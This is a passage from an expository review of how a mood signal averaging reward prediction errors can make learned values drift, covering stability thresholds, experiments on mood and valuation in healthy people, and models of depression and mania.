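The same analysis shows that that version is much more stable. If the bias adds w × mood to the reward, T becomes −(ηₕ + ηᵥ), which is negative for every w. Mood still raises the estimate, but the next real reward then falls short of it, which lowers mood. With discrete updates, swings persist only if w exceeds 1/ηᵥ + 1/ηₕ − 1, which is 19 when both step sizes are 0.1. When mood averages the biased errors, the corresponding limit is 1.9.

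Models fitted to people differ in which reward they use to update mood. *Navigating Uncertainty* (Lavín, García and Fuentes, 2024) presents its account of mood as that of Eldar and Niv and keeps the multiplying bias, but it updates mood with the actual reward minus the expectation, rather than the perceived reward minus the expectation. The study fitted this model to 22 people to examine confidence, not stability, but the model drifts far less readily than the original. The phrase "a running average of prediction errors" fits both versions, so predicting whether an agent will drift requires knowing whether its mood tracks the reward it received or the reward it perceived.

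The published model is also simpler than most artificial agents because it ignores future states. If the agent's single state leads back to itself and the agent discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 10 has a long-run value of 1,000. Repeating the derivation with a prediction error that includes the next state's value changes the condition to r ln f > 1 + (1 − 0.99) × ηᵥ/ηₕ. With r = 10 and equal step sizes, the threshold for f falls from 1.22 to 1.11, and the period near the threshold grows tenfold, to about 630 updates. A far-sighted agent thus tolerates less mood bias, because its estimate takes much longer to catch up with a change in perceived reward and has a correspondingly weaker calming effect.

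### Later dynamical analyses

The most thorough later treatment comes from psychiatry. Chang and Chou (2018), in *A Dynamical Bifurcation Model of Bipolar Disorder*, study a version in continuous time, in which mood adds to the reward:

dm/dt = ηₘ × (f m + r − v) − k m − k₃ m³

dv/dt = ηᵥ × (f m + r − v)

The expression in brackets is the biased prediction error. The term k m pulls mood back to neutral at a rate that can differ from ηₘ, the rate at which surprises change it, and the cubic term k₃ m³ replaces tanh as the limit on extreme moods. The resting point becomes unstable when

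f ηₘ > ηᵥ + k

If k equals ηₘ, dividing by ηₘ gives f > 1 + ηᵥ/ηₘ. This is the earlier condition with f in place of r ln f, because mood now adds to the reward. So the two models give the same threshold even though they limit mood differently.

Chang and Chou also analyze what happens above the threshold. They draw a box around the resting point and prove that no path starting inside can leave. A two-variable system that stays inside such a box and has no stable resting point must settle into a repeating loop, called a limit cycle. They identify the change at the threshold as a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, meaning that the loop starts small and grows gradually as the sensitivity f ηₘ rises. Below the threshold, a sensitivity of 0.3 times the critical value gives an almost smooth return to the truth, while 0.9 times gives a long series of fading swings. An engineer could in principle look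 for such swings as an early warning.

If k is zero, the system passes directly from smooth decay to growth, without the fading swings in between. The warning therefore appears only if mood returns to neutral by itself.

Chang and Chou also simulated rewards that jump to random levels at random times instead of staying constant. Above the threshold, the oscillation kept its own timing, with the effects of the reward changes added on top. Below it, agents with higher sensitivity strayed further from the true reward and had larger mood swings. In a noisy environment, then, behavior changes less sharply at the threshold than the formula suggests, because frequent surprises keep restarting swings that would otherwise die out.

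In their analysis, drift can also have a lasting direction if mood responds more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones. As long as both responses produce swings, the resting point is unstable roughly when the average of the two sensitivities exceeds the critical value, so a weak response in one direction can offset an excessive one in the other. Once the system oscillates, its estimates no longer centre on the true value. In simulations with a sensitivity of twice the critical value for good surprises and half of it for bad ones, expectations were systematically too high, and swapping the two sensitivities made them too low. The imbalance also matters after a change in reward, even when both sensitivities are below the critical value. When the reward fell to −4 and then rose to 4, the expectation of an agent more sensitive to bad surprises overshot on the way down and had not recovered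 by the end of the run.

In bistable models of mood swings, by contrast, mood has two stable states, one high and one low, and only an outside shock moves it from one to the other. Chang and Chou suggest distinguishing the two kinds of system by how they respond to a long run of bad events, when an oscillating system should keep swinging and a bistable one should stay low. Bistability could make an artificial agent hold a wrong estimate indefinitely, which the loop between mood and learned value cannot do.

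These models have weak support as explanations of illness. *A critical evaluation of dynamical systems models of bipolar disorder* criticizes many of them for never defining mood or explaining why it fluctuates, and names Chang and Chou's model as a possible exception because it builds on reinforcement learning. This weakness matters less for drift, because the mathematics holds for any agent that runs these equations, whatever causes bipolar disorder.

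### From one estimate to a neural network

All of these analyses concern an agent that stores each estimate separately. Modern agents compute their estimates with a neural network, whose parameters are shared across many states. No one appears to have published a simulation of such an agent with the full loop, in which mood biases the reward and is updated from the resulting biased errors.

Existing work covers parts of the loop between mood and learned values. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) gave a simulated cleaning robot a running average of the size of its last five prediction errors, to show human teachers when it was learning. The robot stores its estimates in a table, and the average does not affect reward, so there is no loop that could become unstable. Chelu and Precup argue that momentum reduces oscillation in their neural-network agents, but momentum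 does not change the perceived reward, so their result does not test the loop either.

The closest evidence comes from programs that subtract a shared average reward from every reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) trained agents to play the Atari game Breakout while updating this average with prediction errors. In some runs the average diverged instead of settling near the true average reward, even though subtracting the average, unlike a mood bias, should be stabilising.

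Rojas and Lee trace the problem to a gap between two measures of error. The first is the target minus the prediction, and the second is the distance the prediction actually moved after the update, divided by the step size. The two are always equal in a table, but they differ in a network because changing the parameters for one state also moves the predictions for others. The gap was larger in a network with 6.7 million parameters than in one with 0.4 million. An average updated with the first measure accumulates this difference, and updating it with the second made it much more stable. However, a related method that used the first measure remained stable on the game Pong, and Rojas and Lee say there may be other causes.

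Their simplest case shows what this could mean for mood. Suppose the agent computes its estimate as a weighted sum of features and corrects the weights after each reward. The estimate then moves by the step size times the error times the sum of the squared features. If that sum is 4, the agent learns values four times as fast as the step size indicates, and with r = 10 and equal step sizes, the threshold for f rises from 1.22 to 1.65. If the sum is 0.25, the threshold falls to 1.13. So the same mood bias could be safe in one state and unstable in another, and a designer could not tell which from the step sizes alone.

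No such formula exists for a deep network, and it is unclear whether sharing parameters would on balance dampen or amplify the loop. Many deep agents also store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. If an agent stored rewards as it perceived them at the time, a good mood could keep raising its estimates long after the mood had passed. If it stored the actual rewards and applied its current mood when replaying them, one surprise could change what it learns from thousands of old experiences. The two designs might drift quite differently, and simulating both would be fairly easy.

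## Experiments on mood and valuation in healthy people

Drift can occur only if surprises change an agent's mood and mood changes how rewarding the next outcome seems. Psychologists have tested both effects in healthy volunteers, usually with games played for small sums of money. They have good evidence that surprises change mood, at least for a few minutes. The evidence that mood changes the value of a reward comes from far fewer people and is mixed.

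### Happiness after a gamble

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people lie in a brain scanner and choose 150 times between a sure amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. On average their money grew from £20 to £28.51, but they ended no happier than they began. Consecutive ratings differed by about 17 points on a 100-point scale.

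A short formula described these movements:

happiness = baseline + fading sum of (w₁ × sure reward + w₂ × expected value of gamble + w₃ × prediction error)

In a fading sum, each trial counts for a fixed fraction of the one after it. The fraction averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound just won. The formula explained 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Once Rutledge and colleagues had accounted for the last ten trials, total earnings did not help predict the final rating.

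A win is both a reward and a pleasant surprise, so a correlation between happiness and prediction errors could reflect reward alone. To separate the two, Rutledge and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 21 people in which about half of the gambles ended without revealing the result, and they entered reward and expectation into the formula separately. At the moment of the outcome, happiness rose with the reward and fell with the expectation, as it should if happiness tracks prediction errors. Higher expectations also raised happiness in their own right, even when the outcome stayed hidden. An attractive gamble therefore makes people happier when they choose it and makes a loss more disappointing afterwards.

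The result has held up well in later tests. One version with 22 people always displayed their current earnings, so it is unlikely that they were just reporting how much they thought they had won. Rutledge and colleagues also released a shorter smartphone game, in which 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. They split the players into 92 groups of 200, and all three weights were positive in every group. The entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) that mostly confirmed the findings. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, recent rewards again predicted happiness, though they explained only 26% of the variation. The paper's formula had no term for expectations, so it supports the fading memory of past rewards more than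 the role of surprise.

These games measure quite a fast signal. Only 0.61 of an outcome's effect remains after each trial, so half of it is gone in about a trial and a half. This makes the signal closer to an emotion than to the slow background state that the word "mood" suggests.

### Which surprises count

In the gambles described above, the screen displayed the odds, so participants didn't have to learn them. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked 75 people to bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed the prize for each car, which changed at random from race to race, but participants had to learn from experience which car won more often.

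This design separates two kinds of error. Suppose a participant thinks a car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. The error about the probability is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. The error about the reward is 10 − 8 = 2 if the prize was 10 points and 90 − 72 = 18 if it was 90. Happiness followed the error about the probability much more closely. Participants gave the prizes about as much weight as the odds when choosing a car, but the size of one prize did not predict the next, and surprises about prize size had little effect on how people felt.

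If mood works this way in general, the loop between mood and learned values may be weaker than the standard model implies. A mood that responds only to errors about the odds would not change when it made a prize seem larger, so it could not reinforce itself. The risk of a self-reinforcing loop would remain wherever the agent has to learn the size of the reward.

Blain and Rutledge also compared a stable game, in which the better car stayed the same, with a volatile one, in which it switched every 20 races. People's learning rate for the odds rose from 0.16 in the stable game to 0.47 in the volatile one, but past events affected their happiness for just as long. If the reward is 10 and the step sizes start equal, tripling only the value step size would raise the threshold for the mood bias from 1.22 to 1.49 under the stability condition for drift. A volatile environment might therefore be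 safer for an agent that adapts as people do, although it would also produce more of the surprises that set off mood swings.

Carrillo and colleagues compared several formulas for mood on a lottery modelled on Rutledge's, a quiz, and a set of puzzles with rigged feedback. In all three, the best formula used only the feedback and left out what people had expected. They have no firm explanation, but they had changed the procedure in two ways. Participants rated their mood after every trial, and they made an unrelated economic choice between the feedback and the rating. Only 54 people played the lottery, so this is weak evidence against the smartphone result, but it suggests that the role of expectations depends on how researchers ask about mood.

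### First impressions and a slow decline

In both of these accounts, recent events count most. Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, propose that early events can matter more. In their model, a person's expectation is the average of all outcomes so far, and mood depends on recent prediction errors and on a sum of these expectations in which older ones gradually fade. The first outcome is part of every later average. Over five trials, ignoring the fading, its total weight in the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1, while the fourth outcome's weight is 1/4.

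Keren and colleagues tested how well each model predicted a person's next mood rating from the earlier ones. Lower numbers are better.

| Gambling game | Median squared error, early events weighted more | Median squared error, recent events weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Random surprises | 0.0165 | 0.0171 |
| Blocks of good and bad surprises | 0.0088 | 0.0097 |
| Blocks adjusted to each person's mood | 0.0137 | 0.0160 |
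| Adjusted blocks, adolescents in a scanner | 0.0066 | 0.0077 |

The advantage is slight in the first two games, where it only just passes a one-sided test, and clearer in the others. Keren and colleagues warn against concluding that early events simply outweigh recent ones, because recent outcomes still enter their model through the prediction errors and an equivalent formula might be interpreted differently. The sessions lasted no more than 40 minutes. The result is still evidence against the idea that mood is only a short memory of surprises. People seem to form a view of how good the whole session is, and that view affects how they feel.

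Mood also falls when people have little to do. Jangraw, Keren and colleagues (2023) collected mood ratings from 28,482 people in 19 groups for *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks*. Among the 886 online participants who began with rest or a simple task, mood fell by 13.8% of the rating scale in 7.3 minutes. It fell at a similar rate in a gambling game whose prediction errors averaged zero. Changing how often people rated their mood, or how long they expected to wait, made no detectable difference. The decline was about half as fast in a smartphone game that people had chosen to play, and it was absent among 450 people who spent seven minutes doing whatever they liked.

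A running average of prediction errors does not predict this decline, because the average should settle at neutral when surprises cancel out. The free-time result suggests that people stuck with a dull task may be comparing it with what they could be doing instead, and a mood that sums advantages would respond to better alternatives. Jangraw and colleagues did not test that explanation directly. They found that people gambled less after a rest period, so the decline affects behaviour as well as ratings.

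A downward drift in mood also distorts simple before-and-after comparisons. A win seems to raise mood less than it really does, and a loss seems to lower it more. Experiments on valuation therefore need to compare winners with losers, as the best-known ones do.

### A seven-dollar win or loss

Eldar and Niv's experiment, which is behind the standard model of drift, had 56 participants. They first learned which slot machines paid 25 cents more often. A wheel of fortune then gave half of them $7 and took $7 from the other half. All participants then played two more games with new machines. In a final game, they chose between machines from before and after the draw that had similar odds of paying. They did not see the results of these choices, so they had to rely on values they had already learned.

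After the draw, winners' mood rose by 0.38 on a scale from −5 to 5, while losers' mood fell by 0.97. Losers' mood may have changed more partly because mood generally declines during tasks. By the third slot-machine game, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

If a good mood makes rewards seem larger, people who won the draw should prefer the machines they played after it, and people who lost should prefer the ones they played before it. Eldar and Niv found this pattern only in people with strong hypomanic traits, as measured by a questionnaire about unstable and elevated mood. People with low scores showed no bias, although the draw affected their feelings too. The result held in 30 people tested outside a scanner and in a separate group of 26 tested inside one.

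When Eldar and Niv asked participants how likely each machine was to pay, the answers showed no sign of the bias (P = 0.88). People with strong hypomanic traits therefore favoured a machine without thinking that it paid more often. This fits the model, in which mood changes how good a reward seems but not how frequent it seems. Questions about the odds alone would have missed the effect. An artificial agent with the same fault could make accurate forecasts while its preferences shifted.

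The brain scans are consistent with this. In 25 people with usable data, Eldar and Niv measured how strongly the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, responded to a payout. Among winners, the response grew more after the draw in those with stronger hypomanic traits, and among losers it shrank. The brain's response to the machines themselves did not change in this way, which makes a general effect on attention or alertness less likely.

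In each group the effect on choices reached P = 0.05, so a pattern at least that strong would turn up about one time in twenty if there were no effect. Combining the two results, which are in the same direction, gives a P value of roughly 0.006. But about half of each group won and half lost, so every comparison rests on around 13 to 15 people a side, further spread out by questionnaire score. Small studies that barely reach significance tend to overestimate the size of an effect. The correlation between hypomanic traits and the fitted mood bias was also modest, at 0.30, so the questionnaire accounted for about 9% of the variation in that bias.

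Eldar and Niv discuss a rival explanation that does not involve mood. If each extra dollar were worth more to people than the last, winners would value a 25-cent payout more than losers would. Most research on money finds the opposite, and it is unclear why only people with hypomanic traits would value money this way. A larger limitation is that the experiment gave each person only one big surprise, so it tested whether a changed mood alters valuation but not whether the altered valuation then changes mood again. Eldar and Niv say testing the full loop would require a series of such surprises.

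### A week on citalopram

In *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020) repeated the wheel-of-fortune experiment with a better design. Sixty-four healthy volunteers took either citalopram, a common antidepressant that acts on serotonin, or a placebo every day for a week. Each person won £7 to £9 in one session and lost a similar amount in another, so the researchers could compare each person's results across the two sessions. Between draws, participants learned which images paid 3 pence more often, and they later chose between images with equal odds.

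Across the whole sample, people preferred images they had seen while in the better mood (P = 0.004). Michely and colleagues did not select volunteers for hypomanic traits, so the bias may be more common than the first experiment suggested. The evidence for the bias was weaker in a second analysis, which accounted for how many rewards each image had actually given (P = 0.049). Half of the volunteers were taking citalopram, so the combined result does not establish how large the bias is in untreated people.

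The drug increased the bias after a win (P = 0.021) but not after a loss. It did not change how happy people were about winning or how well they learned which images paid out. Michely and colleagues also used a session without a draw to check whether the drug simply made people prefer whatever they had seen last, and found no such effect.

These results support treating the mood bias as a separate quantity, because the drug seems to have changed it without changing mood or the step size. The drug also changed the bias by different amounts for good and bad moods. The standard model cannot represent this difference because it uses a single number for the bias in both moods. The model that best fitted the volunteers' choices used a separate number for each.

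Michely and colleagues also showed participants some images from an earlier session again, before or after the draw, with their outcomes hidden. Citalopram increased the influence of a good mood on the value of these familiar images too, even though participants received no new information about them. The drift equations don't include this effect, because in them mood can change an estimate only when a reward arrives. If recalling an old value in a good mood is enough to raise it, mood can alter learned values even without a new reward.

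### Delayed tests and a null result

A mood bias matters more for drift if it outlasts the mood. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, Pulcu, Guinea and colleagues (2024) waited at least a day before testing preferences. They ran two studies, with 45 and 74 people, using abstract shapes that paid 2 pence with different probabilities. Winning or losing on a wheel changed participants' mood but did not significantly affect how well they learned.

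At the later test, people gave slightly more weight to shapes they had learned after a win than to those learned after a loss. In the study with 45 people, this bias was not significant after one day (P = 0.08) but was after two (P = 0.014). In the study with 74 people, it was barely significant (P = 0.047). The effect of the draw also depended on how often a shape paid in the smaller study, but this did not replicate in the larger one. Pulcu and colleagues suggest that differences in design may explain the discrepancy, since the smaller study used different odds before and after the draw.

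The delayed preference is some evidence that mood can change stored values, but it may not be the same bias that Eldar and Niv found. Pulcu and colleagues asked people to pick the shape they thought had paid more often, and paid them for being right. A preference in that test could come from a distorted memory of the odds, and Eldar and Niv's slot-machine players did not show that distortion.

In *What is in the feedback?*, Bakic, De Raedt and colleagues (2015) had students vividly relive a happy, neutral or sad memory, then learn by trial and error which of two keys went with each picture. Students repeated the memory exercise throughout the session to maintain the mood. The exercise changed mood as intended, but the three groups did not differ in accuracy, learning rate or willingness to explore. An earlier study by Bakic and colleagues had found a higher learning rate in happy participants.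 The researchers suspect that the new participants were less aroused, and that a pleasant but calm mood may not be enough to affect learning.

The null result is weak evidence for two reasons. With 14 to 17 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for this kind of research. It also measured accuracy, which the mood-bias model hardly predicts will change. If a steady good mood makes every reward look 20% larger, the best option remains the best, and accuracy need not change. The wheel-of-fortune experiments avoid this problem because they compare options that people learned in different moods.

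### Mood and unrelated choices

Mood can also affect decisions without changing any learned value. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018), in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, alternated quiz questions with offers of a physical challenge. Participants could accept or decline each challenge, which was to squeeze a handgrip with just the right force, for a stated gain if they succeeded and a stated loss if they failed. The researchers rigged the quiz to create good and bad spells, and told participants that the quiz did not affect the challenge.

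People accepted more challenges when they were in a better mood, after accounting for the stakes and the difficulty (P = 0.028 among the 23 who rated their mood). Brain scans of a separate group of 23 suggested how this happens. In good spells, activity between trials was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in judging value, and participants then gave more weight to possible gains. In bad spells, it was higher in the anterior insula, which responds to unpleasant events, and they gave more weight to possible losses. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* reports a similar pattern from electrodes inside the brains of 30 people.

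Together with the larger quiz study by Heerema and colleagues, this is fairly consistent evidence that mood changes what people are willing to do. But participants got no feedback on their handgrip attempts, so they had nothing to learn from. The effect resembles the mood-dependent thresholds that Nettle and Bateson describe, so it is not evidence that mood distorts learned values.

Vinckier and colleagues also reported evidence for the mood bias itself. The formula that best fit their 23 participants' ratings included an effect of mood on how good the quiz feedback seemed, and this effect was positive on average (P = 0.01). Carrillo and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later estimated this effect in a much larger sample and found an average indistinguishable from zero across all their tasks combined.

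### Measuring one person's bias

Individuals can have a mood bias even if the average bias is zero. Carrillo and colleagues found that a formula with a bias still fitted the ratings better than one without it, and that individual estimates varied widely in both directions. A good mood may make feedback seem better to some people and make the next success seem less impressive to others. That would fit Eldar and Niv's finding that the bias depends on personality, but the estimates for individuals are poor.

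A little algebra explains why. In simplified form, with a neutral baseline, the formula that Carrillo and colleagues fitted is

perceived feedback = feedback + δ × old mood

new mood = γ × old mood + ω × perceived feedback

Here γ is the fraction of mood that survives from one trial to the next, ω is the weight of feedback and δ is the mood bias. Putting the first line into the second gives

new mood = (γ + ωδ) × old mood + ω × feedback

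The bias and the persistence of mood appear only as a sum, so someone with γ = 0.70, ω = 0.06 and δ = 1 would give the same ratings as someone with γ = 0.76 and no bias. The full formula has a baseline and a limited rating scale, which help only slightly to separate the two. When Carrillo and colleagues simulated people with known biases and realistic noise, the correlation between the true and estimated bias was below 0.40.

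Mood ratings alone are therefore a weak way to detect a mood bias, and this limitation also weakens the positive result from Vinckier and colleagues. Choices between options learned in different moods are more informative, because a mood that only lasts longer would not make one of two equally good slot machines more attractive. Carrillo and colleagues add that their tasks required no learning and contained no single large surprise, and that most of the evidence for the bias comes from experiments that had both.

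The same participants repeated the tests two weeks later. Their baseline mood and the effect of feedback on it were reasonably stable, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in most tasks. The mood bias showed little or no stability. Some of that change may be real, since nobody checked whether participants' everyday mood had stayed the same. By contrast, the influence of mood on economic choices was stable in the participants who took the quiz.

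Step sizes are also hard to measure. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, had 69 people play one learning game and 47 play another, each twice, five weeks apart. For learning from gains, the correlation between the two sessions' estimates never exceeded 0.24. The same methods gave correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7 for simulated players whose step sizes stayed fixed, so real people probably changed how they learned between sessions. Mood explained a small part of this change. Happier people learned less from losses in one game but not in the other, and happiness was not related to learning from gains in either game.

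This limits the use of the stability condition for drift, which depends on a mood bias and two step sizes. Eldar and Niv hope to predict the timing of mood cycles from a person's measured bias. With current methods, the same person could easily fall on the other side of the stability threshold in a second session.

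## Depression and mania as faults in a global signal

The moods in depression and mania are far more extreme than any a wheel of fortune can produce. A person with depression has low mood, or little interest in anything, for weeks or months. Mania is almost the reverse, an abnormally high or irritable mood with great energy and confidence. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania, or of a milder form called hypomania, and usually of depression as well. Several theories explain these conditions as a fault in a signal that affects how a person judges everything. The theories differ on which part of the system is faulty, and only some of them imply that learned values drift away from the true rewards.

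### Cycles from an excessive mood bias

The loop between mood and learned values could explain bipolar disorder by driving mood up into mania and down into depression. Moningka and Mason (2024) argue in *Misperceiving Momentum* that people with bipolar disorder are especially prone to such cycles.

The evidence is inconsistent for an older theory that these people simply respond more strongly to rewards. Moningka and Mason count about as many brain-imaging studies that found weaker responses in patients outside major episodes as studies that found stronger ones. A mood bias could explain the inconsistency, since averaging over a whole session might show a stronger response than normal, a weaker one or no difference, depending on how the session went.

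The theory explains the time between episodes less well. Above the stability threshold, the model's mood keeps swinging, whereas many patients are well for long periods. An agent just below the threshold fits these patients better, because its mood stays steady until a surprise sets off a series of fading swings. Episodes would then need triggers, and there is some evidence of triggers in patients. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2026 review, links reaching a goal to increases in manic symptoms.

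Depression without mania is harder to explain with this loop. The loop responds almost equally to good and bad surprises, so it should produce highs as well as lows. In Chang and Chou's version, mood responds more to bad surprises than to good ones, which can keep expectations too low, but then much of the explanation comes from that imbalance rather than from the loop.

### Low mood from unequal step sizes

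An agent with no mood bias can still be disappointed on average if it learns more from good surprises than from bad ones. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the agent's step size is 0.2 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones. From the correct estimate of 0.5, a win raises the estimate by 0.1 and a loss lowers it by only 0.05, so the estimate climbs. It settles near 0.67, where a win adds 0.2 × 0.33 and a loss subtracts the same amount, 0.1 × 0.67.

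At that point the agent expects 0.67 and gets 0.5 on average, so its average surprise is about −0.17. A mood that averages surprises will hover around −0.17 for as long as the agent keeps choosing this option. For a chance p of winning and step sizes a for good and b for bad surprises, the general result is

settled estimate = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

average surprise = p − settled estimate

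If the reward is certain, the average surprise is zero whatever the step sizes, and at a 90% chance of winning it is only −0.05. The theory therefore predicts low mood where outcomes are hard to predict. It also predicts that a bigger prize won't help for long. If the prize doubles to 2, the average surprise is +0.33 at first, but it falls to −0.33 once the estimate adjusts, and mood ends up lower than before.

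This agent expects too much, whereas people with depression tend to be pessimistic. Swapping the step sizes makes the agent pessimistic, with an estimate of 0.33, but its average surprise is then +0.17 and its mood is good. Keeping the original step sizes and adding a strong enough mood bias gives low mood and pessimism together. Suppose mood averages the biased errors and the agent adds its mood to every reward. Mood still settles at −0.17, but each reward now looks 0.17 smaller, so the estimate falls to 0.5, the true average. If the agent adds 1.5 times its mood instead, the estimate falls to about 0.42, which is too low. With or without the bias, the model doesn't explain why an episode of depression ends, because nothing in it makes the step sizes equal again.

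### A scale that has shifted

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an explanation of depression and mania that doesn't involve learning. Byrnes uses "valence" for the brain's evaluation of a person's current thought. The brain keeps a thought with positive valence, which can then lead to action, but drops a thought with negative valence and looks for another. On this hypothesis, depression occurs when the valence of every thought shifts down, and mania occurs when it shifts up.

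Suppose, for illustration, that a person acts on a plan only if the thought of it has a valence above zero, and that these valences follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of all plans then pass. If the whole curve moves down by 2, only about 2% pass, and getting out of bed takes a long search for a thought that makes it seem worthwhile. If the curve moves up by 2, about 98% pass, including reckless plans. The shift matters because the threshold stays at zero. If the person only compared plans with each other, an equal shift in every value would not affect their choices.

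Byrnes also suggested that narcissistic personality disorder results from extreme valence, where almost every thought is judged very good or very bad. If the standard deviation in the example rises from 1 to 3, the share of thoughts between −0.5 and 0.5 falls from 38% to 13%. Byrnes withdrew this third hypothesis in 2026, in favour of one that starts from unusually strong reactions to other people's attention.

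The other two accounts are still speculative, as Byrnes says. They fit the symptoms quite well, especially the loss of energy in depression and the poor judgment in mania, but they explain little of how an illness develops. Byrnes sees no strong mechanism by which low valence now would cause low valence later, and expects low valence to last as long as its cause does. This conflicts with the mood-bias theory, whose explanation relies entirely on such feedback.

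### High standards that adjust too slowly

Zavlis, Bentall and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Mood Instability*, start from the standard a person uses to judge outcomes. Their formula for how an outcome feels is

felt value = 1 / (1 + e^(−weight × (reward − standard)))

The felt value lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is neutral. The weight determines how strongly a person reacts to the gap between reward and standard. The standard tracks rewards using the same update rule as an ordinary value estimate, with its own step size. In the simulations, rewards stay near 20, 60 or 100 and change level every 50 trials.

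A healthy agent has a weight of 0.05 and a step size of 0.2. If its standard is 60 and rewards rise to 100, the first reward of 100 feels like 0.88, but after ten more it feels like 0.55. For a second agent with a step size of 0.001, it still feels like 0.87 after fifty. Zavlis and colleagues compare the second agent to a person with bipolar disorder, because it stays elated through a good period and miserable through a bad one. If its standard starts at 100 instead, an ordinary reward of 60 feels like 0.12, which they compare to depression. If its standard starts at 20, the same reward feels like 0.88, as in mania.

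The episodes in this model follow circumstances, whereas a strong mood bias can produce cycles even when rewards are constant. This model also differs in that its standard moves towards the actual reward, not the felt one, so the standard slowly approaches the truth however distorted the agent's feelings are. This matters for drift because an agent could have something like a mood disorder without learning any false values from it.

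The theory predicts that people distinguish less between different outcomes during an episode, which Zavlis and colleagues believe nobody has tested. An agent whose standard has adapted to rewards near 20 assigns rewards of 10 and 30 felt values of 0.38 and 0.62. An agent whose standard is still 60 assigns them 0.08 and 0.18, which are closer together. The model wrongly allows mania without depression, which clinicians rarely see, if it exists at all. To repair the theory, Zavlis and colleagues suggest that slow learners also tend to have high standards, but they have no direct evidence for this.

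### Beliefs about uncertainty and control

*What is mood?* treats mood as a long-run expectation about how predictable the results of action will be. In this account, depression is a firm belief that they are unpredictable, while mania is an equally firm belief that they are predictable and under control. An anxious person also expects unpredictable results, but is less sure of this than a depressed person.

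The more firmly the belief is held, the more slowly evidence changes it. Suppose two people both expect 20% of their actions to succeed, but one person's belief has the weight of 100 past attempts and the other's has the weight of 5. After ten successes in a row, the first expects a success rate of 27% and the second expects 73%. According to *Modelling mood updating*, healthy beliefs of this kind are loose enough for events to change them.

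Related theories focus on control alone. *The resource elasticity of control* (2026) formally defines control as the fraction of reward that a person can obtain by acting. Suppose 10 points are available and a person must give up 3 to act. Someone who believes the fraction is 80% expects to gain 5 by acting. Someone who believes it is 20% expects to lose 1, so they do nothing and, if they are wrong, never find out. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* explains passivity similarly, arguing that exploring an uncontrollable environment is pointless because a person cannot reliably use what they find. Animals that learn they have no control in one place also behave as if they have none in new places, which psychologists call learned helplessness.

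The theories differ most clearly about what happens when a person's life gets better.

| Proposed fault | Rewards stay as they are | Rewards improve for good | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mood bias | Swings continue once a surprise starts them | A high, then swings around the new level | Too high and too low by turns |
| Larger step size for good surprises | Low mood while outcomes are uncertain | A brief lift, then low mood again | Too high, unless a mood bias lowers them |
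| Valence shifted down | Low mood while the shift lasts | Depends on what caused the shift | Not specified |
| High, slow-moving standard | Low mood, with very slow recovery | Mood improves at once | The standard slowly approaches the truth |
| Firm belief that actions don't work | Low mood and inactivity | Little change until the person acts | Too little faith in acting |

No patient study has compared these predictions side by side. Each existing study tests one or two links in one theory, usually in a small sample.

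### A roulette test of the mood bias

Moningka and Mason carried out the most direct test of the mood-bias theory in patients. They reanalysed brain scans of 21 people with bipolar disorder, none of whom had been in a major episode for at least two months, and 21 matched controls. Each person had placed 272 bets on a roulette wheel, with a 25% or 75% chance of winning £3 or £9. For each person, Moningka and Mason calculated one set of accurate prediction errors and another in which the momentum of recent outcomes distorted each new reward. They then tested whether the difference between the two sets helped explain activity in the striatum.

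The effect was clear in patients, averaging 0.75 (P = 0.006), but not in controls, where it averaged 0.19 (P = 0.22). This pattern can easily arise by chance, so it does not show that the groups differ. Comparing them directly gave P = 0.075, apparently from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.15. Moningka and Mason think some controls may also have had a strong bias, since hypomanic traits vary in the general population, and they report evidence for this.

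Moningka and Mason also could not estimate the strength of the bias from the patients' own choices, because the screen displayed the odds and participants had nothing to learn. They instead used the average bias that Eldar and Niv had estimated in people with strong hypomanic traits. The study can show that patients' brain activity resembles what such a bias would produce, but not how strong the bias is in bipolar disorder or whether it exceeds the stability threshold. Participants also did not rate their mood during the game, so the link between momentum and mood is an assumption in this study.

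In both groups, activity in the left anterior insula followed the momentum of recent outcomes. Moningka and Mason also predicted that the insula would pass this signal on too strongly in patients, so that its activity would become more closely linked with the striatum's when the biased errors were high. The link did strengthen in controls, but it weakened in patients (P < 0.001), and more so in those with more manic symptoms. They now suggest that the connection normally puts a reward in context and so limits the bias. On this account, which they call speculative, patients may have too little control over the bias, rather than an insula that passes on the momentum signal too strongly.

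### Risk, lithium and learning across days

A larger study also points to a missing brake. Scholl, Panchal and colleagues (2025), in *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment*, recruited 35 people with bipolar disorder and 77 volunteers. Of the volunteers, 37 had low scores on a questionnaire about past periods of elevated mood, and 40 had high scores, which suggest a risk of bipolar disorder. For up to 50 days, participants rated their mood at home and made 20 choices a day between two gambles, with the odds and the possible gains and losses shown on screen.

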